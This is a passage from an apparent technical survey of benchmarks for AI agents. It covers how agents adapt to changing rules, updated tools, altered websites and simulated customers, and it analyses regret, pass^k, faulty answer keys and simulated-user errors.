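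Repeating an old probe after the change is especially useful, since any difference in the payoffs proves that the rule has changed. A given model tended to identify more of the change in episodes where it repeated more probes. But agents are instructed to avoid redundant probes "such as repeating the same case". This advice stops being sensible once the rule may have changed, so some of the failure to notice the change could come from agents following it. Repetition alone isn't enough, though. DeepSeek repeated 16 probes per episode to Gemini's 10 but identified less of the change.

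### Static and dynamic regret

Regret measures how much reward an agent lost compared with some better way of acting. Qian and Wei (2026), in *Achieving Optimal Static and Dynamic Regret Simultaneously in Bandits with Deterministic Losses*, define two versions, which differ in what they use for comparison. Static regret compares the agent with the best single action, used at every step. Dynamic regret compares it with the best action at each step. If rₜ(a) is the reward for action a at step t, and aₜ is the action the agent took, then:

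Static regret = maxₐ Σₜ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Dynamic regret = Σₜ maxₐ rₜ(a) − Σₜ rₜ(aₜ)

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions for 100 steps. Action A gives a reward of 0.8 per step for the first 50 steps and 0.3 afterwards. Action B gives 0.5 and then 0.8. The best single action is B, with a total reward of 65. The best sequence is A for the first 50 steps and then B, with a total of 80.

| Strategy | Total reward | Static regret | Dynamic regret |
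|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 55 | 10 | 25 |
| Always B | 65 | 0 | 15 |
| Switch from A to B after step 50 | 80 | −15 | 0 |
| Switch from A to B after step 60 | 75 | −10 | 5 |

An agent that switches ten steps late has a static regret of −10, because it still does better than it could with any single action. "Always B" has a static regret of zero, although it loses 0.3 per step for the first half of the run. *Smooth Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) prefers dynamic regret for this reason.

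Dynamic regret sets a very high standard because it compares an agent with an ideal sequence of actions that switches exactly when the rules change, without having to detect the change. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) gives an example in which even an optimal agent's dynamic regret grows in proportion to the number of steps. High dynamic regret is therefore evidence of poor adaptation only if another agent could have done better with the same information.

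Run and Ding define recovery time as the number of steps until the agent's reward is close to the best available. The late switcher recovers in ten steps, and the agent that always chooses A never does. An agent that lost 0.1 on each of the 50 steps after the change would have a dynamic regret of 5, the same as the late switcher, but might never recover fully.

Calibrated accuracy is closely related to dynamic regret. We can rewrite its formula as 1 − (1 − p)/(1 − b), where 1 − p is the agent's average regret on the rescaled payoffs and 1 − b is the average regret of random choice. GPT-6 Sol's 61.9% means it had about 38% as much regret as an agent choosing at random. Because calibrated accuracy is an average over the whole episode, it doesn't measure recovery time, so we also need the scores for each batch. In the last two batches, the six models that had learned something were still 7 to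 19 points below their level before the change. On average, none of them fully recovered in the 40 to 56 cases after the change.

How quickly an agent detects a change depends on where the change occurs. In the example, the agent is using A when A's reward falls, so it notices immediately. If B had risen to 1.0 while A stayed at 0.8, an agent that used only A would not notice. The agent has to try B occasionally, and it earns less each time B is still worse. Qian and Wei show that an algorithm can keep both kinds of regret near their theoretical minimum if rewards contain no noise, the number of changes is known and the changes are fixed in advance. This is impossible if the environment can respond to the agent, for example by making B worse again as soon as the agent discovers that it has improved. AdaExploreBench tests the easier situation because it fixes its changes in advance.

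### NS-Gym: what if the agent knows about the change?

Without the drift in AdaExploreBench, the agent no longer has to notice a change or learn a second rule. We could separate these two difficulties with a run that announces the change but not the new rule. *NS-Gym* (Keplinger, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes this option in its tests for reinforcement-learning methods.

NS-Gym takes standard environments and changes their settings over time. In Frozen Lake, for example, an agent crosses slippery ice, and the probability that it moves in its intended direction can fall. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart while the pole's weight or gravity changes. The designer specifies separately when a setting changes and by how much. The agent can receive no notification, a message that something has changed, or a message that also gives the size of the change. Methods that plan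 ahead can also receive an up-to-date model of the environment.

Notifying an agent of a change helps only if the agent has some way of using the information, and caution can sometimes replace notification. On CartPole with continuous changes, a planner that searches through possible futures scored 703 with notification and 149 without. AlphaZero, which combines search with a trained neural network, scored 204 with notification and 251 without. On Frozen Lake, a cautious planner that prepares for the worst case succeeded in 71% of runs with or without notification.

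Keplinger and colleagues didn't test language models, and their planners use an explicit model of the environment that a language-model agent may not have. Their design would still be easy to apply to language models. If GPT-6 Sol scored much higher on AdaExploreBench when told "the rule has just changed", its main problem would be noticing the change, and an alarm outside the agent could help. If its score stayed the same, the problem would be learning the new rule.

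### WildGrid: noise and a changing agent

WildGrid, the grid game by Pezeshkpour and Hruschka described earlier, adds two difficulties that AdaExploreBench leaves out. The first is noise, since the agent may misread up to a fifth of the cells it sees and up to a tenth of its moves may fail at random. Payoffs in AdaExploreBench are exact, so a single contradictory probe proves that the rule has changed. In WildGrid, a failed move could be due to worse conditions or chance, and the agent needs several failures to tell the difference. The second difficulty is that looking further than usual uses energy, while AdaExploreBench has no penalty for probing.

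The second difficulty is a change in the agent itself. At step 100, its moves can become less reliable and its sensing can use more resources, even though the map looks the same. This imitates a model or tool update partway through a task. However, successful runs by the four stronger models averaged between 23 and 85 steps, depending on the model and grid size. Most of these runs probably ended before step 100, so the success rates are weak evidence of whether the agents could adapt to this change.

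The agent also receives a log of recent events that records WildGrid's environmental shifts, so they are not fully hidden. Some disruptions helped the agent. GPT-5.2 won nearly every game when the environment teleported it every ten steps, perhaps because this let it see more of the map, although each setting had only five games. WildGrid combines noise, costs and several kinds of change at once, which makes it look more like real use than AdaExploreBench does but also makes its scores harder to explain.

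### Do synthetic rules predict real adaptation?

The main argument for synthetic rules is that they give the designer control. The designer knows the best action in every case, can remove the change while keeping everything else the same, and can invent rules that no model has seen in training. Real changes rarely allow this, but they tend to come with clues. AdaExploreBench's instructions for generating rules use machine uptime as an example. Uptime is normally good, but if a shutdown was due, it means that someone skipped required maintenance. A real planner would probably have heard about the shutdown, whereas the benchmark's agent sees only the numbers and has to accept that their meaning has reversed.

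Three people rated 40 of the episodes for plausibility and found the reversals the least convincing part, although 78% of their ratings were still favourable. An agent that doubts a strange reversal may therefore be using sensible background knowledge, but the benchmark counts its doubt as a failure to adapt.

The choice of score also affects how well an agent appears to adapt. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools and silently changed which group worked. One of its scores is based on the share of an agent's calls that go to the working group. When a previously useless group became the working one, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite both scored low (0.14 and 0.15), but GPT-5.5 completed the task in 87% of turns and Gemini in 39%. GPT-5.5 was calling several groups each time, so its calls usually included one that worked.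 That would be a bad strategy if each call cost money or booked a table, but a good one if extra calls did little harm.

Instructions also made a large difference for GPT-5.5. When Ye told agents to keep using whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch after a failure, GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, while Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32. A low score can therefore mean either that the agent can't adapt or that nobody told it which strategy to use, and testing with a single prompt doesn't show which.

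Models also hold on to old rules in other synthetic tests. In a card-sorting test where the matching rule changes without warning, *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025) found that most models made more errors by sticking with the old rule than in other ways, while people showed the opposite pattern. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) used games with unfamiliar rules, such as one in which stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion. The best human players scored higher than the best agents and recovered more often after setbacks. Irrelevant changes could also disrupt the agents, which sometimes learned more slowly when the characters or layout changed but the rules stayed the same.

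This agreement makes it more likely that the weakness is real. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of a model's score with how well the same model copes with a change in actual use, but none of these tests includes one. Until there is such a comparison, AdaExploreBench is more useful for finding out why an agent fails than for predicting how often it will fail at work.

It can also help in designing remedies. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that stores each rule as a testable claim about what an action does under particular conditions. The agent can't rely on a claim until independent evidence supports it, and a counterexample narrows or suspends the claim. In the factory episode, the two probes that differed only in the output trend would have counted against the old rule. The agent recovered after unannounced changes in MiniGrid, a set of simple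 grid worlds. However, requiring independent evidence probably also delays its use of a new rule after a change. In an episode with only five batches left, that delay could do more harm than the old mistake.

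## MCPEvol-Bench: tools that change between versions

In AdaExploreBench, an agent has to infer a changed rule from its payoffs. Changes to software tools are usually easier to discover, because an updated tool comes with updated instructions. Many agents still do worse after such updates, and *MCPEvol-Bench* measures the decline using tools that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP).

MCP, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools, such as one that searches for train tickets. For each tool, the server supplies a name, a description in ordinary language and a list of parameters, or inputs. The model reads these, chooses a tool and fills in the parameters, and the server returns the result. When a tool changes, someone may have to rewrite a conventional program that relies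 on it, but a model should need no rewriting because it can read the new description at the start of its next task.

### How often tools change

The researchers began by testing 1,869 real, remotely hosted servers every week for three months. In the first week, 72.7% worked, but by the twelfth week only 52.0% did. The researchers attribute the decline to incompatibilities that arose as the software changed, though a server that its owner had stopped maintaining could produce the same errors.

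MCPEvol-Bench also traced the published code of 515 servers through 9,273 versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the initial tools and deprecated another 22.1%, for a total of 54.6%. The paper's introduction describes all of these tools as "deleted or replaced", which overstates the disruption. The most common changes in the published code were rewording a tool's description and adding a new tool.

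### Eleven mutation operators

Old versions make poor test material because many of them no longer run. The researchers therefore created new versions of 123 servers, which together had 1,272 tools. They turned the patterns from the field study into 11 mutation operators, each an instruction for making one kind of update:

- Tools: add a tool, replace one, remove one and move its function into another, or add one and rewrite the descriptions of related tools.
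- Parameters: add optional parameters, change which values the tool accepts or requires, remove parameters, or add and remove parameters while updating the tool's description to match.
- Descriptions: reword the description of the tool, of its parameters, or of both.

In each round of updates, Claude Opus 4.5 chose an operator that suited the server and edited the server's code. DeepSeek-Chat then wrote test calls to check the edited tools. The updates were supposed to preserve everything the server could originally do. Agents attempted 201 tasks with the original servers, again after three rounds, and again after five.

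In one task, the agent must find morning high-speed trains from Beijing to Shanghai for a travel plan. With the original server, it gives the ticket tool the two city names, receives all the trains between them and earns a perfect score. An update then adds a note to the parameter's description that another tool can look up station codes. City names still work, but the agent now looks up codes and searches only between one station in each city, and its score falls to 5 out of 10.

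Another update gives the ticket tool optional minimum and maximum prices. GPT-5.4 could have left these out and searched as before, but when it searched for trains from Hangzhou to Beijing, it set both to zero and found no trains. Its score fell from 10 to 4.

### Relative drops and percentage points

DeepSeek-Chat also scored each run from 1 to 10 for how much of the task the agent completed. The table shows average scores for six of the 12 models.

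| Model | Original servers | After three rounds | After five rounds | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.74 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.61 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.93 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 6.28 | 5.94 | 5.32 | −15.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 5.05 | 5.19 | 5.16 | +2.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 3.84 | 3.88 | 3.93 | +2.3% |

The published drops of 13.7% for GPT-5.4 and 14.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 are relative. GPT-5.4 lost 0.99 points from a score of 7.23, which is 13.7% of that score. In the judge's instructions, each point stands for about a tenth of the task's requirements. GPT-5.4 therefore went from meeting roughly 72% of the requirements to roughly 62%, a drop of about 10 percentage points.

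However, the judge's instructions on wasted tool calls contradict each other. Under one, these calls should not lower the completion score, but under another, any part of a task done with a redundant call counts as 0% perfect. GPT-5.4's separate score for efficient planning fell from 5.71 to 3.87, so some of its apparent failures may be requirements it met inefficiently. Three human experts ranked each task's runs across the three versions, and their rankings mostly agreed with the judge's (average correlations of 0.73 to 0.85). This agreement is stronger evidence for the direction of the drop than for its size.

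The benchmark also reports an Evolutionary Competency Score, which is an agent's mean score on a task across the three versions minus the standard deviation. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 6.09. The measure penalises improvement as much as decline, so an agent that scores 6, 7 and 8 gets the same result as one that scores 8, 7 and 6.

### Which updates hurt

Adding a tool lowered the three strongest models' scores by an estimated 0.96 points, and adding one while rewriting related descriptions lowered them by 0.90. Rewording a tool's description lowered scores by 0.81, even though the tool still worked the same way. Removing a tool lowered them by only 0.13. Replacing a tool raised scores by 0.10, and removing parameters raised them by 0.08.

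Removing tools probably had only a mild effect because the operator moves each removed tool's function elsewhere, so the agent can still do the same things with fewer options. After the updates, agents made about a third more errors in planning and in interpreting results. They did not make significantly more malformed calls or choose the wrong tool much more often. This matches the train examples, in which the agent made a valid call to the right tool but requested the wrong information.

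The estimates for individual operators are rough. Most servers went through several updates, and the researchers divided the change in score equally among those updates. Claude Opus 4.5 also chose which update each server received, so it may have chosen different operators for different kinds of server.

The researchers tried three additions to GPT-5.4 on the most heavily updated servers. Its score rose from 6.24 to 6.71 with a memory module, to 6.60 with reflection on past mistakes, and to 6.52 with explicit planning. They did not report the same comparison on the original servers, where the additions might have helped just as much.

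### Do the simulated updates resemble real ones?

The researchers compared simulated and real updates using three models that convert code changes into lists of numbers, so that similar changes get similar lists. On one model, simulated and real updates had a similarity of 0.63, compared with 0.71 between consecutive real updates and 0.42 between random pairs. On the other two, simulated updates resembled real ones slightly more than real ones resembled each other. The simulated code therefore looks realistic, but similar code changes can affect an agent very differently, and one extra sentence in a description was enough to spoil the Beijing search.

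A more direct test used 50 older, still-working versions of real servers. On 86 tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 with the current versions and 6.63 with the older ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 7.33 to 6.47 and Claude Opus 4.6 from 7.40 to 7.10. These relative drops of 4% to 12% are close to those in the simulation, which suggests that real differences between versions affect scores about as much as simulated ones. But the test replaced current versions with older ones, so it does not show that real updates make servers harder to use.

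### ProEvolve: one change across linked tools and data

A new feature often affects several tools and the data behind them. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProEvolve, a system for making such changes consistently. It represents an online shop or an airline's booking system as a graph. The nodes are types of data, such as a user's ID or an order's ID, and the links show how a tool gets from one to another. Adding a buy-now-pay-later option, for example, means adding the instalment plans, the conditions for using them and the checkout tools together. A language model proposes the change to the graph, and ProEvolve updates the code, data and tests to match.

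Each sequence starts with the original system, adds a capability, then adds a shortcut (such as one tool that goes straight from a user to their past purchases), and finally removes something. Fifty sequences produced 200 versions of the shop.

GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop, 65% after the addition, 77% after the shortcut and 45% after the removal. Four of the five models did worse after the removal than in the original shop. GPT-5's tool calls per task also rose from 8.1 to 20.6, which Li and colleagues attribute to repeated attempts to use tools that no longer existed.

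This is almost the reverse of the pattern in MCPEvol-Bench, where additions hurt performance and removals did little harm. One reason is that ProEvolve's removals can take away a capability or a route to some information, whereas MCPEvol-Bench moves a removed tool's function to another tool. ProEvolve also creates new tasks for each version, so its scores reflect both the changed shop and the different tasks. Its changes accumulate, so the last version differs from the original by an addition and a shortcut as well as a removal.

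Li and colleagues also gave agents records of their work in earlier versions. Most models then made fewer tool calls but completed no more of their tasks, and some completed less. Such records can save time, but they can also lead the agent to rely on tools that have since changed.

### EvoHarnessBench: failing old tasks after gaining new tools

*EvoHarnessBench* (Ke, Patil and colleagues, 2026) keeps every task the same and only adds to what the agent can use. The paper calls an agent's surroundings its harness, which includes its tools, skills (written procedures for particular jobs) and any helper agents it can delegate work to. The 802 tasks come from two existing benchmarks, EnterpriseOps-Gym and Agents' Last Exam. In the calendar tasks, for example, the agent starts with 17 tools, then has 24, then 28. The earlier tools stay available and work as before, so a solution to an old task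 still works.

Backward transfer measures how the agent's score on old tasks changes as the harness grows. Let P(t, i) be the agent's success rate on the tasks introduced at stage i when it has the harness from stage t. If there are T stages and nᵢ tasks introduced at stage i, then:

Backward transfer = Σᵢ nᵢ [P(T, i) − P(i, i)] / Σᵢ nᵢ, for i from 1 to T − 1

Suppose an agent solves 12 of 20 tasks at the first stage and 5 of 10 new tasks at the second. At the third and final stage, which has a larger harness, it solves 9 of the original 20 and 6 of the later 10. Its successes on these 30 tasks have fallen from 17 to 15, so its backward transfer is −2/30, or −6.7 percentage points. The relative drop is 11.8%. Tasks introduced at the final stage do not count, because the agent never attempts them with a larger harness.

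Ke and colleagues report worst-case changes of −5.3% when tools were added, −4.0% for skills and −34.7% for helper agents. They describe the measure as relative in the main text, but the formula in their appendix gives percentage points. The helper-agent figure must be relative, because the agent passed only about 4% of those tasks overall and could not have lost 34.7 points. Losing a third of its successes therefore means failing about two more tasks in every hundred. The pass rate had an uncertainty of about 2 points, so the result is weaker evidence of a decline than −34.7% suggests.

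When agents on EnterpriseOps-Gym failed tasks they had previously solved, it was more often because the lead agent stopped calling helpers it had used successfully than because new helpers distracted it.

A larger set of tools could also help. GPT-5 passed 26.0% of the EnterpriseOps-Gym tasks when it had only the tools listed as necessary for each, and 30.2% when it had the full catalogue. The extra tools may have given it other ways to complete the tasks or check its work. But it used almost three times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) with the full catalogue.

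### SkillShift-Bench: learned skills on altered pages

Agents can also write their own procedures, which then go out of date. *SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) lets agents learn skills on one version of a website and then tests them on altered versions. The sites are private copies of GitLab (software projects), Magento (online shops) and WordPress (publishing). The altered GitLab and Magento sites are much later releases, while the altered WordPress site has the same content in a different visual theme. Each of the 355 tasks keeps the same goal, relevant data, required functions and scoring across versions.

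Either version can have one of two further disturbances, either a change to the page's styling and underlying code or a pop-up that covers the page until the agent dismisses it. The table shows success rates for ASI, a method that saves successful procedures as short programs.

| Website | No disturbance | Altered styling and code | Pop-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version on which the agent learned | 53.7% | 48.8% | 24.4% |
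| Later version or new theme | 41.8% | 33.2% | 15.8% |

In one Magento task, a learned skill filters orders by choosing a status from a menu. After the page's code changes, the skill tries to use a table heading as if it were the menu, and the agent repeats the failed action until it runs out of steps. The pop-up lowers the success rate more, even though dismissing it once clears it for the rest of the run.

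Outdated skills probably explain only part of these losses. ASI called a saved skill an average of 0.18 times per task on the undisturbed original sites. A pop-up would also obstruct an agent with no saved skills, and the main comparison does not include such an agent.

Chen and colleagues also tested a remedy that leaves the skills unchanged. Before acting, the agent compares possible actions and checks which the current page allows. With GPT-5 mini, this raised ASI's average success rate from 37.9% to 41.3%. The largest gain, from 26.7% to 33.2%, was on the original sites with pop-ups.

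### Are the tasks harder, or broken?

An agent can score lower after an update because it adapts badly, the new version is harder for any agent to use, or the update has made the task impossible. The four benchmarks differ in how well they distinguish these explanations.

| Benchmark | Same tasks in each version? | Does the agent bring experience from an earlier version? | Evidence that tasks remain solvable |
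|---|---|---|---|
| MCPEvol-Bench | Yes | No | Model-written tests of the updated tools |
| ProEvolve | No | Only in the memory experiments | Code tests; 96.0% of shop versions and 86.7% of airline versions had no tool defects |
| EvoHarnessBench | Yes | Only in separate experiments on learning | The original tools remain available |
| SkillShift-Bench | Yes | Yes, as learned skills | People confirmed a solution in every condition |

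Testing each tool separately, as in MCPEvol-Bench, does not prove that a whole task still works. A simple check would be to replay the tool calls from a successful run on the original server against the updated one. The updates are meant to preserve old functions, so the calls should still succeed. If they do, the task can still be completed, and an agent's failure on it is the agent's fault. If they fail, someone needs to find another solution or discard the task.

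A solvable task may still suit one server version better than another. DeepSeek-Chat generated the MCPEvol-Bench tasks from the original servers, and the researchers decided which to keep partly through trial runs on those servers. If some of those runs succeeded by luck, scores would fall on a second attempt even without an update. Agents also scored lower on older real versions, which may be because the tasks suit the current versions best or because the older ones lack useful features. The researchers could test whether task fit explains the lower scores by generating half the tasks from the original servers and half from the updated ones, then running every task on both. If agents do worse on the updated servers in both halves, task fit cannot fully explain the drop.

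Neither check shows whether old experience hurts the agent's performance. In MCPEvol-Bench, the agent starts every task afresh with the current descriptions, so it could know about the original tools only from the model's training. By Run and Ding's argument, a test like this mostly measures how well an agent handles a new task. The results are still useful to a company that wants to know whether an update will make its tools harder for agents to use.

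To separate the effect of old experience from the effect of a harder website, a second agent serves as a control. It uses the same model but has never worked with the old version. Suppose an agent with learned skills succeeds on 54% of tasks on the old website and 42% on the new one, while an agent without skills succeeds on 48% and 43%. The first agent's success rate drops by 12 points and the second's by 5, so about 5 points of the first agent's drop come from the harder website and the other 7 from skills that no longer help. On the new site, the skilled agent does slightly worse than the one without skills, so it would do better to discard its old skills and learn again.

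## τ²-bench: a company's rules and a customer who also acts

The people in Gaia2 give scripted replies, but in τ-bench, a 2024 test of customer-service agents, a language model plays the customer. The agent works for an online shop or an airline. It can look up and change the company's records, and it must follow a written policy. In the shop, for example, it must first confirm the customer's identity, and it may cancel a pending order only if the customer no longer needs it or ordered it by mistake.

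The simulated user has private instructions. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) reproduces an airline task in which a customer wants to take the same flight as earlier in the month, this time with a second passenger, for up to $500. If the price is higher, she will travel alone. The agent has to learn this through conversation. It succeeds if the database ends in the expected state and the agent's messages contained the facts the customer needed.

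In τ-bench, the customer can only talk. Barres and colleagues added telecom tasks in which the customer can also act. The agent has 13 tools for the phone company's records, and the customer has 30 for checking and changing the phone.

### Repairing a phone through someone else

In one task, John Smith's phone shows "No Service". The test has switched on airplane mode and loosened the SIM card. The repair goes as follows:

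1. The agent asks Smith for his details and finds his account.
2. It asks whether airplane mode is on and whether the phone has any signal. Smith opens the network status, which lists airplane mode as on and the SIM card as invalid. He reports the airplane mode and the missing signal but doesn't mention the SIM card.
3. The agent asks him to turn airplane mode off. He does, but there is still no signal.
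4. The agent asks him to check the SIM card, and he reports that it is invalid.
5. The agent asks him to take the card out and put it back. The signal returns.

The verifier then checks that the phone has service. The agent changed the phone only by persuading Smith to act, and it knew only what he chose to report about the phone. The next state therefore depends on the customer's action as well as the agent's. Barres and colleagues model this as a decentralised POMDP, in which two players have their own actions and observations but share a state and a reward. Because the reward is shared, Smith has no reason to mislead the agent, though he may be unhelpful.

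A program builds these tasks by combining faults. Each fault comes with code that creates it, the actions that fix it and a check that they worked. The program confirms that the fixes together solve the task and that every fix is needed. It produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them.

### The cost of sharing the tools

Barres and colleagues also ran the telecom tasks without a customer, giving the agent all the tools. On Smith's phone, the agent made the same four tool calls that Smith had made, but it saw the invalid SIM card in the first status report.

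GPT-4.1 completed 34% of the tasks when it shared the tools with the customer, and 18 percentage points more when it had them all. o4-mini completed 42% when it shared the tools, and 25 points more when it had them all. The faults and the final check were the same in both conditions, so the gap measures how much working through another person lowers the completion rate, separately from the difficulty of repairing a phone.

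However, the agent without a customer also received a ticket with a summary of the problem and a description of what would count as a solution. Smith's ticket included his name, his number and a note that he would be satisfied once the status bar showed a signal. Some of the gap may therefore come from this extra information, and some from mistakes by the simulated user. Giving the agent the same ticket in both conditions would remove the difference in starting information.

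In a third condition, the agent received the full list of repairs but still had to get the customer to carry them out. Both models did better than in the ordinary shared condition, and o4-mini gained more, so the models had also had trouble working out the repairs. Long tasks were hard in every condition. With shared tools, success fell almost to zero on tasks that needed more than seven actions. The advantage of giving the agent all the tools also shrank on longer tasks, from 30–40 points to less than 20.

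### pass^k: succeeding every time

An agent that handles a request correctly three times out of four will let down many customers. τ-bench therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that k repeated runs of a task all succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate for that task is:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The benchmark averages the result over all tasks.

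Suppose an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 runs. Its pass^1 is 6/8, or 75%. There are 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs, and 15 of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^4 is 15/70, or 21%. Raising 75% to the fourth power would give 32%, but this method overestimates on average because a success rate that is too high by chance raises the result more than an equally low one reduces it. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds. Here pass@4 is 100%, because only two runs failed and any four must therefore include a success.

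Two agents with the same average success rate can have very different pass^k values. An agent that always succeeds on three-quarters of tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^4 of 75%, while one with a 75% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 32%. The first agent's failures are also easier to manage, because a company can send those tasks to human staff.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency separately from success. If p is an agent's success rate on a task, its consistency is (2p − 1)², which equals 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails. They tested 15 models and found that overall reliability, which includes consistency, had improved much less than accuracy. An agent that usually fails can score higher on consistency than one that usually succeeds. On Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*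 leaderboard, an agent with 32.1% accuracy has a consistency of 0.69, while one with 78.5% accuracy has 0.50. pass^k avoids this problem because repeated failure doesn't raise the score.

### Higher scores and faulty tasks

The 2025 scores are out of date, and Stanford AIMS's *tau2-bench* page lists the benchmark as saturated. The table compares GPT-4.1's original results with scores from *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, October 2026), a study that also produced a Japanese version of the benchmark. All scores are averages over single runs (pass^1).

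| Model | Airline | Retail | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, 2025 | 56% | 74% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.3% | 81.3% | 85.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 87.3% | 80.7% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 86.7% | 88.9% | 98.5% |
| Claude Fable 5, Japanese version | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |

Telecom was the hardest set for GPT-4.1 but is now the easiest for most of these models. The airline and retail scores are harder to interpret because many of the tasks were faulty. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu et al., 2025) estimated that errors in the original tasks limited even a perfect agent to about 70% on airline and 92% on retail. One answer key gave a customer a $150 certificate for a delayed flight, although the policy allowed this only after a change or cancellation. Many instructions were also too vague. For example, a customer with two credit cards on file might ask to pay with "the credit card", and the verifier would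 accept only one of them.

These faults could change which model looked best. GPT-5 scored 45.3% on the original airline tasks, behind Qwen3-Thinking and Claude Sonnet 4. It scored 78.9% and came first on the version that Cuadron and colleagues corrected. Part of its gain may be due to the clearer instructions, which made some tasks easier as well as fairer.

Later revisions removed many of the errors but not all. Yano and colleagues still had to repair 6 of the 50 airline tasks and 12 of the 114 retail tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 27.8% of runs on the six airline tasks before repair and 77.8% afterwards. The repaired tasks had also been translated into Japanese, but translation generally lowered scores on the other tasks, so it probably doesn't explain the improvement. On 41 airline tasks that needed no changes, the model scored 95.1% in English.

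Auditors can also disagree about the rules. In one retail task, the answer key included exchanging an item for an identical one, and Cuadron and colleagues changed the key because they read the policy as forbidding this. Yano and colleagues found no rule against such exchanges and changed three retail tasks so that the agent could make them. The policy's wording may have differed between versions. But if careful reviewers can't agree on what a policy allows, an agent that fails the task may have read the policy differently.

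Yano and colleagues also found a fault in the scoring. The benchmark treated empty replies and malformed tool calls as technical problems and excluded a run from the score if they persisted after three retries. Qwen3.5-4B, a small model that often made these errors, scored 93.3% on the airline tasks, above GPT-5.6 Sol. Counting the excluded runs as failures lowered its score to 28.7%. The table uses the corrected scoring.

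Sierra, the company behind the benchmark, has since added harder tasks in *τ³-Bench* (2026). One set involves a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. At launch in March 2026, the best model completed about 25% of the banking tasks, and only 40% when given exactly the documents it needed. Another addition tests agents on phone calls with background noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26–38% of tasks under these conditions, compared with about 85% for text agents that reason before replying.

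### The simulated customer

An agent can also fail because the simulated customer makes a mistake. Barres and colleagues had people check conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both the agent and the customer. The customer made at least one error in 47% of airline conversations, 40% of retail ones and 16% of telecom ones. It made errors serious enough to prevent success in 13%, 12% and 6% of them, respectively.

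τ²-bench attributes the drop in customer errors to the phone. A customer who can only talk has to rely on written instructions to keep track of everything, and may invent an answer. Smith can look at his phone, and his instructions tell him to report what it shows. He may use a tool only when the agent asks, and only one at a time. The overall drop in errors is too large to be chance, but the drop in serious errors, from 6 in 50 retail conversations to 3 in 50 telecom conversations, could be due to chance. Telecom customers also have simpler aims, since most just want the phone to work, and this may explain part of the improvement.

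Yano and colleagues found a similar pattern more recently when they ran GLM-5.2 as the agent on their Japanese tasks. A judging model attributed 36 of 63 retail failures to the simulated user and 23 to the agent. In telecom, the agent failed 6 of 342 runs, and the judging model attributed two of those failures to the user. The simulated user followed its guidelines less well in Japanese than in English, so its share of retail failures may be lower in the English version. Still, once an agent succeeds in most runs, a large share of the remaining failures may not be the agent's fault.

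A simulated user can follow its instructions perfectly and still not behave like a person. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the customer in the 165 original τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 language models. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of runs with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated users. People wrote short messages in 29.0% of their turns, compared with 1.0% for GPT-4o, and were polite in 15.3%, compared with 49.0%. The models also tended to give all their details at once, so the agent didn't have to ask for them.

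That makes the simulated customers easier to serve, but it may not explain the whole gap. People can misread their instructions, and if they ask for the wrong thing, the agent can't leave the database in the expected state. The participants were also paid to play a role, and a real customer trying to recover her own money might be clearer about what she wants, or much less patient.

Simulated users can make an agent look either better or worse than it does with people. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) chose 18 retail tasks according to how often GPT-4o succeeded in five runs with a simulated user. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded in 30.8% of runs with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded three times out of five, it succeeded in only 39.0% of runs with people. Chance in how the tasks were selected probably explains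 part of the first result, because GPT-4o would have succeeded on some of those tasks in five more runs with the simulated user.

Changing the simulated user alone also changed scores. On the full set of retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A difference of this size between two agents is weak evidence that one is better if they faced different simulated users.

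The average also hides differences between customers. In the same study, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of runs with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that testing with a single simulated user can't reveal. The gap remained after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty.

More detailed instructions may not make simulated users more like people. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to imitate the human habits they had found, some of its behaviour became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons, then repeating a smaller set of tasks with people to check that the ranking of agents stays the same.

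### The company's side

In both benchmarks, the customer can argue, but the company appears only as a fixed set of rules. No manager asks the agent to keep refunds down or makes an exception for a loyal customer. The score also misses some rule violations. An agent that skipped the identity check could still pass a retail task, because the check doesn't change the database.

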